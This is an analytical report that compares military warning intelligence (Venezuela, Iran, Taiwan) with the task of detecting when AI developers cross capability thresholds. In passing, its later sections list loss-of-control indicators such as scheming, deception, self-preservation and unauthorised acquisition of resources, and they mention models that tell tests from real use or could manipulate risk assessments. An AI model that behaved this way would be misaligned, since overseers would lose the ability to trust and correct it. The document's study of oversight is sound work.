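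Wirtz later made this into a general theory. Surprise is most attractive to the weaker side, because it makes possible an operation that would be hopeless against an alert opponent. The stronger side concludes that the operation would be hopeless and dismisses reports of it. The theory fits Egypt in 1973 and Hamas in 2023 very well, but it fits Iraq in 1990 badly, because Iraq was much stronger than Kuwait.

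Erik Dahl disagrees with much of this in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He accepts that broad warnings are usually available before an attack, but thinks they are too general to act on, so leaders who ignore them are not especially foolish. In his view, governments prevent attacks when they have precise intelligence about a particular operation and leaders willing to use it. His best comparison is between Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later. Before Midway, American codebreakers told Admiral Chester Nimitz roughly where and when the Japanese fleet would strike, and he risked his carriers based on that intelligence.

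Dahl also studied attacks that governments had prevented, which most writers on surprise leave out. This is an advantage, but many of the prevented attacks were terrorist plots, which police can stop with a few arrests, unlike an attack by an army.

The two explanations are less opposed than they seem, because the same evidence can convince one official but not a more sceptical one, as happened over Ukraine in 2022. An official who puts the chance of attack at 1 in 100 needs evidence that is 99 times as likely to appear if an attack is coming than if it is not, to reach even odds. Few indicators are that strong, and those that are, such as an intercepted order, tend to arrive late.

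Copple (2024) writes in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* that American military planners often assume intelligence will give them "unambiguous warning" in time for final preparations. She describes a meeting at which officers spent more than 90 minutes trying and failing to agree on what the term meant. She wants plans that start from ambiguous warning, based on whether an adversary is ready to fight.

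Her account of 1973 gives another example of a badly chosen indicator. Israeli intelligence expected Egypt to open any war by bombing Israeli airfields, so it watched Egypt's air bases and judged the air force unready. Egypt had decided against those raids because it expected to lose too many aircraft.

Copple is right that certainty usually comes too late, but her account of Ukraine shows how easily hindsight makes an indicator look certain. She counts the field hospitals of 19 February 2022 as tactical warning of the invasion, but satellites had photographed a field hospital in Crimea ten days earlier and another near Voronezh in April 2021, when no attack followed. Her claim that there have been dozens of failures for every success like Ukraine is an impression and isn't based on a count.

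Acting on ambiguous warning can also be expensive, as Israel's call-up of May 1973 showed. Copple's advice works best for cheap measures, such as Ukraine's dispersal of its aircraft and ammunition in 2022.

### The American buildup near Venezuela

In August 2025 the United States began sending warships and aircraft to the Caribbean, officially to fight drug smuggling. On 2 September it began attacking boats it accused of carrying drugs. President Trump wanted Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, out of power, so outside analysts had to judge whether the force was there to catch smugglers, to frighten Maduro or to attack him.

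CSIS had named two indicators of attack and invasion in advance: the arrival of an aircraft carrier, and tent cities in Puerto Rico to house large numbers of troops. In late October CSIS's *U.S. Carrier to the Caribbean* reported that the carrier Gerald R. Ford was on its way and that there were no tent cities. A carrier's fighters fly too fast to be much use in searching for smugglers' boats, but they are very good at bombing. The deployment also could not last long, because the navy has only three or four carriers at sea at a time and other commanders wanted this one.

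CSIS's *Trump Has Sufficient Firepower to Launch Immediate Strikes on Venezuela* also estimated that American ships there carried about 115 Tomahawk cruise missiles, with around 70 more coming. After the Ford arrived on 11 November, *Trump's Caribbean Campaign* (2025), also from CSIS, put the total at about 170, similar to the number available for limited campaigns such as Libya in 2011. It compared the United States to an archer with an arrow drawn, who must soon shoot or lower the bow. It expected long-range strikes, probably launched from outside Venezuelan airspace, and ruled out an invasion unless Maduro's government fell apart or far more troops arrived, at least 50,000 by its estimate.

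In December six EA-18G Growlers, jets that jam enemy radar, landed in Puerto Rico. TWZ's *EA-18G Growlers Deploying To Puerto Rico An Indicator Of What's To Come* (2025) argued that the deployment went beyond a normal show of force, because drug-smuggling boats have no air defences to jam. It listed missions the jets could support, including landing and extracting special forces. But TWZ's Tyler Rogoway warned that their arrival did not mean strikes would begin soon.

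Grey Dynamics' *Growling Before the Bite*, written with information up to 16 December, was more definite. It argued that a second group of Growlers was probably a precursor to an attack, because the Ford already carried some and more would add nothing to a display of force. It acknowledged that the new jets might be replacing others, or that Washington might be trying to deceive Maduro into giving up. The possibility of deception deserved more weight, because photographs of the Growlers were public within a day and a government that wants its threat believed has good reason to send equipment that experts treat as a sign of attack.

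By the middle of the month, tankers, gunships and combat rescue aircraft had joined them, according to TWZ's *More KC-135 Tankers Deploy To The Caribbean* (2025). The rescue aircraft were perhaps the most informative, because a strike made only with long-range missiles would put no American crews over hostile territory and so would not require them.

On 3 January 2026 helicopters carried special forces into Caracas, where they captured Maduro and his wife. About 150 aircraft took part. According to Janes, General Dan Caine, the senior American officer, confirmed that Growlers helped disable the air defences. *Budgetary Costs of U.S. Military Operations in Venezuela* (Homestead and Kavanagh, 2026) gives the number of known deaths as about 75.

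The analysts who stressed the Growlers had therefore picked a good indicator. CSIS correctly predicted that there would be no invasion, and it had said that Washington was probably considering strikes on Venezuela's leaders. It wrongly expected American aircraft to stay outside the country, even though its own count included about 150 special operations troops on a ship in the region. The Soufan Center's *Trump Ratchets Up Pressure on Maduro as Washington Turns Focus to Venezuela* (2025) came closest, saying on 2 December that strikes might evolve to include special forces raids, though its accuracy is hard to score because it said only that they "might".

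Even so, the raid "still surprised the world", according to Modern War Institute's *Eight Military Takeaways from the Maduro Raid*. Outsiders could see the ships and planes, but these could have supported many kinds of attack. The few preparations specific to a capture were indoors or secret. CSIS's *What Just Happened in Venezuela?* (2026) describes months of rehearsal, a replica of Maduro's house, and sources who knew where he slept. The timing was no easier to predict, since the raid came 53 days after the Ford arrived.

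Crowds of forecasters predicted fairly well whether a strike would come. sai_39 (2025) asked users of the forecasting site Good Judgment Open about this in *When will the US publicly acknowledge that it executed a military strike*. While a strike before 8 December was still possible, they gave about 38 percent to the following three months, more than to any other period. The final forecast on a separate Good Judgment Open question, *Before 1 December 2025, will the US publicly acknowledge that it executed* (2025), was 8 percent, and no such strike came by that date.

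Bettors were more erratic. On the betting site Polymarket, the odds of a strike fell from 65 percent on 1 November to about 25 percent on 10 November, while the carrier was approaching (Boz, *Prediction markets*, 2025). The odds that Maduro would lose power stayed in low single figures for weeks. They began to rise only on the evening before Trump announced Maduro's capture (Axios, *Someone made a huge profit predicting Maduro's capture. Here's what happened*, 2026).

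### The American buildup around Iran

The next test of the indicators came within weeks. In January 2026 Trump threatened Iran over its killing of protesters, then demanded that it give up its nuclear programme. By late February the American force in the region was the largest since the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

In *Here's what we know about the buildup of U.S. military assets*, Toropin and Finley (2026) reported that volunteers who track military flights had counted more than 85 tankers and 170 cargo planes heading there in mid-February, compared with about 30 tankers before the strikes of June 2025. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution told them that the United States could hit what was left of Iran's nuclear programme with B-2 bombers alone. He inferred that the larger force was meant to attack other targets in Iran and defend against retaliation.

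CSIS's *U.S. Military in the Middle East* (2026), updated on 24 February, made several checkable judgments:

- The cargo planes were carrying equipment and munitions for aircraft squadrons and did not point to a ground force.
- The force was about the size used in Operation Desert Fox, a four-day bombing of Iraq in 1998.
- It was too small for an air campaign of several weeks, which would need a larger supply buildup first.
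- The United States was unlikely to attack Iran's leaders.

Four days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran together, and Israeli aircraft killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. CSIS had been right about the cargo planes but wrong about how long the campaign would last. Its *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* found American forces still hitting 300 to 500 targets a day.

That assessment also helps to explain the error. The long-range missiles that both sides of the argument had been counting are scarce and cost about $3.5 million each. Once the attackers had destroyed much of Iran's air defence, American aircraft could fly overhead and drop guided bombs costing less than $100,000 each. The stock of missiles therefore limited how the war could begin far more than how long it could last. Matthew Savill of the Royal United Services Institute had come closer in The Guardian's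 *Iran deal prospects will be clear within 10 days, Trump says* (2026). He estimated that the two carriers could together fly several hundred strike missions a day for a few weeks, though he still asked what the buildup was for.

The forecast about Iran's leaders is harder to assess. CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* suggests that Israel attacked the leadership targets while the United States concentrated on military ones, so CSIS may have been correct about American targets. But the forecast would have badly misled anyone who used it to judge whether Khamenei was in danger. CSIS had analysed the American force as though it would fight alone, despite evidence that it would not. JINSA's *U.S.-Israel Joint Operations Against Iran's Regime* notes that American fighters and tankers deployed operationally to Israel for the first time that week. CSIS mentioned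 the fighters' reported arrival but did not treat it as a sign of a joint attack.

Iranian officials made a similar mistake about how long an attack would last. They expected a short, very destructive campaign against their missiles, according to *Iran considers its response to potential renewed US-Israeli strikes* (Vatanka, 2026).

Public deadlines were a poor guide to the date of the attack on Iran. bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* reported that the White House gave Iran 15 days on 21 February. The attack came seven days later, two days before technical talks were due to start. A better sign appeared on 27 February, when the American ambassador to Israel told embassy staff that anyone who wanted to leave should go that day.

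Someone may also have traded on advance knowledge of the attack. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (2026) describes six new Polymarket accounts that made about $1.2 million by betting on a strike in the final hours before it. In the Venezuela case, a new account had turned roughly $30,000 into $436,000. The likelihood ratio for sudden bets from new accounts is unknown, because new accounts that bet on an attack and lose do not make the news and nobody has counted them. The lead time is a few hours at best, and an attacker could fake the signal and lose only the money it bet.

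In both buildups, counting troops worked well for ruling out a ground invasion, because 50,000 soldiers need housing. Counting ships and missiles was much less useful for predicting what a president would attempt with a small force and a willing ally.

### Culver's timetable for an invasion of Taiwan

Most of the judgments about Venezuela and Iran came after the buildup had started. *How We Would Know When China Is Preparing to Invade Taiwan* (Culver, 2022) lists the indicators before a buildup, as the early warning staffs did. John Culver spent 35 years at the CIA, mostly working on East Asia. The last column of the table adds explanations other than a coming invasion.

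| Time before the attack | What Culver expects | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| At least a year | A surge in production of missiles, rockets and other munitions | Long-term military expansion |
| 6 to 12 months | The armed forces stop discharging personnel | Pressure on Taiwan |
| 3 to 6 months | Most regular training stops; crews overhaul nearly all major equipment | Fear of an American attack |
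| At least 3 to 4 months | National mobilization; officials commandeer ferries, aircraft, trains and trucks | A very expensive threat |
| No date given | Blood drives; field hospitals near ports and airfields; fuel units with pipelines at civilian ports; cancelled leave | A threat, or an unusually realistic exercise |

Culver adds economic signs. China might tighten controls on money leaving the country, sell assets held abroad, stockpile medicines, ration oil and gas, and stop exporting critical minerals. He also expects travel bans for the elite and a campaign to prepare the public for heavy casualties.

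Some of these indicators are much stronger than others. By Culver's own account, China stopped discharging troops in 2007 to increase pressure before elections in Taiwan, and no attack followed. Stopping discharges is therefore good evidence that a drill is not routine, but much weaker evidence that war is coming. National mobilization looks far stronger, since China has not ordered one since 1979, the year it invaded Vietnam. But provinces practise for it, and a leaked transcript from Guangdong in 2022 describes a mobilization exercise involving hundreds of thousands of people, almost 1,000 ships and 20 airports. To distinguish real mobilization from practice, an analyst would need to check whether the ferries actually left commercial service, in how many provinces, and for how long.

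Munitions production may already have lost much of its value as an indicator. China has been expanding its missile industry for years, so an analyst would have to spot a surge on top of steady growth.

One objection is that a leader who expects a quick victory may skip the preparations, as Russia skipped many in 2022. Culver replies that China would have to carry an army across a wide strait and assume that the United States might fight. This argument is convincing for ships, because soldiers cannot reach Taiwan without them, whereas Russian troops could drive towards Kyiv without enough fuel or ammunition. It is less convincing for blood drives and field hospitals, which an overconfident planner could leave out.

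Culver's list has passed one easy test. He wrote in October 2022 that a war in 2024 would already require some of the measures on it and that they were not happening. No war came in 2024, but someone who predicted peace every year would also have been right.

### Drills that could become a blockade

On 29 December 2025 China announced an exercise around Taiwan called Justice Mission 2025 and began it the same day. Its forces practised blockading ports, and the next day they fired rockets into waters near the island. The exercise was over by the end of the month. China has held several large drills of this kind since 2022. Each one gives its forces practice and makes the next look more normal.

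Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, has called China's drills around Taiwan rehearsals. In February 2025 he warned that the "fig leaf of an exercise" could soon hide the signs of a real operation. Taiwan's defence ministry told parliament in December 2025 that units would fight without waiting for orders if China attacked suddenly.

Culver thinks an invasion could not be kept secret in the months beforehand, but he and the people who worry about drills mostly have different attacks in mind. His timetable is for a full invasion, and he lists the seizure of small islands near the Chinese coast, a blockade and an economic quarantine as separate options. People who worry about drills are usually thinking of a blockade or a missile bombardment, for which the ships, aircraft and launchers in an exercise may already be in place.

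An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an invasion in the next three months at 2 percent and the chance of a blockade at 5 percent. Also suppose that national mobilization would come before 95 percent of invasions but only 10 percent of blockades. If the analyst confirms that there has been no mobilization, the chance of an invasion falls to about 0.1 percent, while the chance of a blockade falls only to 4.6 percent.

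A raid on Taiwan's leaders, like the one that captured Maduro in Caracas, would also require few of the preparations on Culver's list. Mark Cancian of CSIS said two days after Maduro's capture that China could not carry out such an operation on Taiwan. If he is right, this gap in the list is not very dangerous for now.

Culver's signs would be harder to interpret if China turned a drill into a blockade and then mobilized for an invasion under its cover. Most of the signs would still appear, but only after the crisis had begun, when China would also have reason to call up reservists and collect blood in case the United States intervened. The signs would then distinguish an invasion from a long blockade much less well than they distinguish an invasion from peace.

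For the first step, the best evidence would probably be whether the force could stay in place. A two-day drill needs no relief ships and few supply ships, but a blockade needs both, along with vessels to stop and board merchant ships. Coast guard ships already take part in some drills, so their presence alone is weak evidence. Boarding foreign cargo ships, or staying at sea past the announced end of an exercise, would be much stronger evidence, though by then a blockade might already have started.

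Official American assessments also distinguish ability from intention. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In March 2026 the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment judged that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. These assessments are compatible, but neither rules out a blockade. A judgment about current plans can also become outdated without any ships moving, as happened with Iraq in the last days of July 1990.

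## What the comparison with AI can and cannot carry

People who follow AI companies from outside face much the same problem as warning analysts. A developer announces that its new model has found flaws in widely used software, or has done weeks of research with little help. The result may be an experiment, a promotion, or a sign that the model has crossed a capability threshold in a lasting way. A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer or government has said would require new safeguards or decisions.

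An experiment resembles a military exercise. Researchers want to find out what a model can do, so they may give it expert help, a huge computing budget and hundreds of attempts, and the result may not recur in ordinary use. A promotion resembles a coercive buildup, because a company displays a real ability in order to influence customers, investors or regulators. A lasting crossing of a threshold resembles an attack, because the model can repeatedly do the work at the level the threshold describes and at a cost somebody would pay.

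The comparison is weakest for promotion, because a company can advertise a result that also crosses a threshold. Its reasons for publishing don't change what the model can do. To assign probabilities to the three explanations, an analyst would have to count a result as promotion only if the company advertised it and it crossed no threshold.

Anyone making the comparison also needs to specify which threshold they mean, because a model may be able to break into well-defended computers without being able to run a research programme.

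### How developers define thresholds

Three leading AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each publish a safety policy that includes thresholds. The table gives examples from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (effective July 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version).

| Developer | Area | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated research | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
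| Anthropic | Sabotage by AI systems | Systems that people rely on heavily, with wide access to sensitive assets, could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Models significantly help people with basic technical training to make them, or replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones |
| OpenAI | Self-improvement, "Critical" level | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
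| OpenAI | Cyberattack, "Critical" level | Models find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |

OpenAI does not release a model that reaches its lower level, "High", until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it requires safeguards even during development. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so the same hacking capability could meet a threshold at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

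Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress requires one year to bring as much improvement as two years would have brought at the earlier pace. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times, so doubling the pace would mean a gain of about 81 times. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects the doubling.

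Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "early-warning evaluations", tests meant to give notice before a model reaches one. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

Most companies use test results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of 12 policies. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, meaning models now score too well for the tests to distinguish between them.

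In October 2024 Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance, partly because predefined tests might miss new risks. In its current policy, Anthropic says it cannot give much detail beforehand about which evaluations will settle the question. That is reasonable when the technology changes every few months. But warning staffs had good reason to write down their indicators in advance, because people easily reinterpret evidence once they know what it would oblige them to do.

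The companies also assess themselves. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of that framework, criticises it for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. These definitions now affect more than company policy because laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on such frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

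### Who already borrows from warning intelligence

The most direct borrowing is by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They take over the distinction between indicators and indications, and cite Patton's article on the Watch Committee's methods. Their subject is loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system. They list seven indicators:

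- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuit of goals that the training did not intend
- gradual drift in behaviour

The paper reports that all seven behaviours had already appeared in experiments or in use by February 2026. Seeing one again reveals little, just as another large manoeuvre revealed little about North Korea in 1950. The paper partly makes up for this with warning levels from 0 to 5, based on how often a behaviour occurs, where it occurs and what harm it causes. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research settings, which usefully separates drills from real operations. But level 4 includes widespread incidents and measurable harm, so a warning at that level would come late.

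Other authors borrow less. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) applies open-source intelligence methods to the same danger, looking for unexpected network connections or signs that a system has copied itself. It also recommends that analysts treat AI companies' safety disclosures as critically as any other source. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for frameworks to monitor signs that someone is developing a capability, spreading it or preparing to deploy it.

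*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion article in the Oman Observer, proposes that the US government convene AI companies and intelligence officials every week to examine incidents and near misses. These meetings would be rather like those of the Watch Committee. Governments have moved more slowly. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention a September 2025 US Senate bill that lists loss of control among the incidents the Department of Energy might have to evaluate.

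This report extends the military cases to AI by comparing experiments, promotions and crossings with exercises, coercion and attacks, and by using costly preparations to test whether an AI company means what it announces. Neither idea comes from these works, and nobody has checked either against a record of AI announcements.

### Measuring how much research AI does

Several proposals concern automated research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard tests of ability may not reflect how much work AI does inside a company. Its metrics include the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour, how researchers divide their time, and how often AI systems subvert instructions or oversight. It recommends that companies and independent organisations collect these figures, with government support.

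*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also recommends tracking the share of AI research tasks that AI has largely taken over, but warns against treating such indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises the opposite worry, noting that neither of the two companies it discusses has said what values of its metrics would trigger limits. A sensible compromise would be to set in advance the value at which somebody must investigate, but leave the response open.

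Even perfect figures on automation would not measure Anthropic's threshold directly. In the company's example, suppose computing power still triples in a year. To reach a total gain of 81 times, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Better algorithms also require experiments, which use computing power that faster researchers do not create. If labour and experiments are equally important, the labour has to speed up by the square of the acceleration in algorithms:

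required speed-up in labour = (speed-up in algorithmic progress)²

That gives a factor of 4 to 9. On these assumptions, a company could make its researchers three times as productive without doubling the pace of progress. So a company that measures a large gain in productivity could be on either side of the line.

### Where the comparison fails

An attack needs a decision and preparations, but an AI capability may appear during training without anybody having decided to produce it. Developers need chips, electricity and staff to train any large model, whether or not it crosses a capability threshold. If a company trains 20 large models and one crosses the threshold, observers will have seen a large training run for all 20, so seeing one has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help them predict which model will cross. A training run has no equivalent of the prisoner-interrogation teams that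 an army takes to a real attack but leaves at home during an exercise.

The comparison works better for thresholds that depend on how a system is used. Anthropic's sabotage threshold concerns systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Someone has to grant that access, and doing so usually leaves a record.

AI systems also often cross thresholds gradually, and few of those crossings can be dated the way the German crossing of the Dutch border can, to a particular morning. OpenAI has said of its recent results only that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), experts disagree about whether a break-in by the company's own models had already met the definition of Critical. Without a date for the crossing, nobody can judge whether a warning came early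 or late, and it may be impossible to tell a false alarm from a correct one.

An AI developer may not know whether its own progress has accelerated significantly. Saddam Hussein may have decided to invade Kuwait only days beforehand, but until then he knew that he had not decided. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing in which Anthropic admits that it has in the past identified a significant acceleration in its own development only after it had occurred. Zinner also reports METR's calculation that the company's private figures for the summer of 2026 implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, where the threshold is 2. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

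Full access did not settle the question either, so a spy inside the company would have met the same disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR but saw only the public version of the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the time the assessment was published.

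A model may also behave differently under test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a summary of a report backed by more than 30 countries, lists models that can distinguish safety tests from real use among its main findings. An armoured division cannot hide its strength from its own general by behaving differently when tested. Anthropic also anticipates in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and could manipulate it.

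Finally, past crossings are too few to give a base rate. Suppose analysts had a list of 30 striking announcements and knew that 3 of them marked real crossings. The true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percent. In practice, analysts would not know which announcements marked real crossings, because companies sometimes act as if a model has crossed a threshold when they are unsure whether it has. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to a new model without having established that the model needed them.

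The thresholds also change. Anthropic revised its definition for automated research in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision addressed a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress run out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Even a short record is hard to use when a development that crosses the threshold under one definition may not cross it under the next.

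### What outsiders can still observe

Outsiders can't see a capability directly, but they can often see what people do because of it. A company that believes a model can do research has reason to assign it research, including work that staff used to handle, and to give it computing power and permissions. If the belief is wrong, the model will waste experiments and fill the company's software with errors. A demonstration for customers would not justify that damage for long. But as with expensive military preparations, a big enough prize can make a display worthwhile despite the losses.

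*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that observers could roughly estimate how capable widely deployed systems are by using them, or from their economic effects and the state of automation. For secret projects, it proposes human sources, including whistleblowers, leaks and interviews by international inspectors. These methods are slower than a test, but they show what a model does in ordinary work, where an experiment with hundreds of attempts is least informative.

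Records of spending and permissions are better evidence than staff opinion. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and thought its employee survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the small sample, the framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

A company's response is also partly observable. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses research or sabotage risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. If a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see the fuller version. Delaying a product or restricting who may use it costs money, so a company is less likely to do either just for an experiment. It might still do so for publicity, because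 describing a model as too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive.

Both kinds of evidence show what the developer believes, which is not always what the model can do. In 2022 Putin relied on an army that could not do what he expected, and a company may hand its research to a model too early because its competitors are doing so. A model may also have an ability that nobody has yet thought to use. Heavy reliance is therefore fairly good evidence that a company is no longer just experimenting, but a lack of heavy reliance does little to rule out a crossing.

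## Candidate indicators of a real AI threshold crossing

Most announcements about AI models rest on benchmark scores and demonstrations, which cost little to produce. Six other signs might be better evidence of whether a model has crossed a capability threshold: spending on AI labour, loss of the human fallback, revenue given up, statements with legal consequences, secrecy and state action, and results that nobody could produce without the capability. Each had at least a partial example in 2026.

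### Why benchmark scores are weak evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems. Running a model on one costs far less than training it, and a high score doesn't commit the company to anything. The company can also choose which results to publish and how many attempts to allow the model.

Capable AI models soon score too high for existing tests to measure their progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of reproducing research results on which AI systems went from about 20 percent in 2024 to the top of the scale 15 months later. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model that spring, could work on tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because it had no tasks longer than that. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder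 to measure. Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reaches a similar conclusion in *When AI Builds AI* and notes that the better evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

Yet the most careful public estimate of acceleration still uses benchmarks. METR tracked Anthropic's models on an index that combines many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. An index like this is much better than a single score, but it can't show whether progress has become twice as fast.

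### Sustained spending on AI labour

OpenAI published two reports titled "Research acceleration" in 2026, both covering its researchers' use of AI agents. The earlier spending figures come from the first, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September. The remaining figures come from the second, published on 18 November, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

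| Measure | Earlier | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 human hours that agents finished without help | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 human hours that agents finished without help | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Daily agent use, median researcher | More than $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use, 90th percentile | More than $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |

A researcher using $2,400 of AI labour a day would use $600,000 worth over a 250-day working year, enough to pay for another skilled employee in most places. But OpenAI calculates these figures at the prices it charges customers. Its real cost is running the chips plus the value of whatever else it could have done with them.

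Computing time can't be stored, so the company has to pay for it again every day and can stop tomorrow without losing anything. The evidence is therefore how long the spending lasts and how many people are doing it. An experiment would involve heavy use by one team for a few weeks, but use at OpenAI is widespread and still growing. Emberson fits a trend to the value of this use at list prices in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues find that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (the units of text that models produce) in June 2026 as in November 2025.

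Spending is easy to inflate, though. Staff can leave agents running on work that nobody needs, and switching to a more expensive model raises the total without adding any work. OpenAI acknowledges that such switches may explain part of the rise. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November report, lists agent use under "inputs", separate from outputs such as experiments and a capability index.

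The success rates are a useful check on wasted spending, but researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents finish 60 percent of easy tasks and 15 percent of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rises from 18 to 69 percent, the overall rate rises from 23 to 46 percent with no improvement in the agents. A shift that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the gain.

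Sustained spending shows that OpenAI is no longer just trying its agents out, but not that the company has reached its "Critical" level for self-improvement, which is far more demanding. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

### Loss of the human fallback

A company loses its human fallback when it reassigns the people who used to do a job, or drops their review of the AI's work, so that the work stops if the AI does. This step is risky because no one corrects the AI's mistakes anymore. It is also hard to undo, because people who leave take their knowledge with them and replacing them takes months.

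A company running an experiment would keep its staff until it knew the result. A company that wanted publicity might announce that AI had replaced some of its workers, but it would have little reason to dismiss people it still needed. A false alarm is more likely to come from a company that wants to cut costs anyway and cites AI because it is a flattering explanation.

There are small signs of this at OpenAI. In September the company wrote that several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance had fallen during the year and one team had stopped holding them. Researchers were also posting fewer questions in one of the main internal help channels. But a team can quickly restart its office hours, and humans were still closely involved in the research. According to OpenAI, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous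 six months had needed at least one human intervention.

Anthropic also seems to have kept human code review as a fallback. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review had become the slowest step in the company's work, and a company that accepts such a delay does not yet trust the model to work unchecked.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would trade 40 percent of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Respondents gave up nothing by answering, so a real trade would be far better evidence.

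Outsiders seldom see who reviews what, and a company can easily keep it secret. An outage of the company's AI agents would be the most revealing event. A day without them would show whether researchers can go back to writing code, or whether most projects stop and the company has lost that fallback, regardless of what it announces.

### Revenue given up

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. According to Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk*, some people thought Anthropic was posturing before its stock market listing, while others saw a real change in what AI could do.

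Later tests mostly favoured the second interpretation. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits (working attacks on a known flaw). On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Epoch found the practical gain in discovering flaws less clear. In its own evaluations, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed the model carrying out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it access.

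Users had more mixed results. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks saw a false positive rate of about 30 percent across Mythos and two other models. The lead developer of Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said Mythos had found one low-severity bug in the program and produced several false positives.

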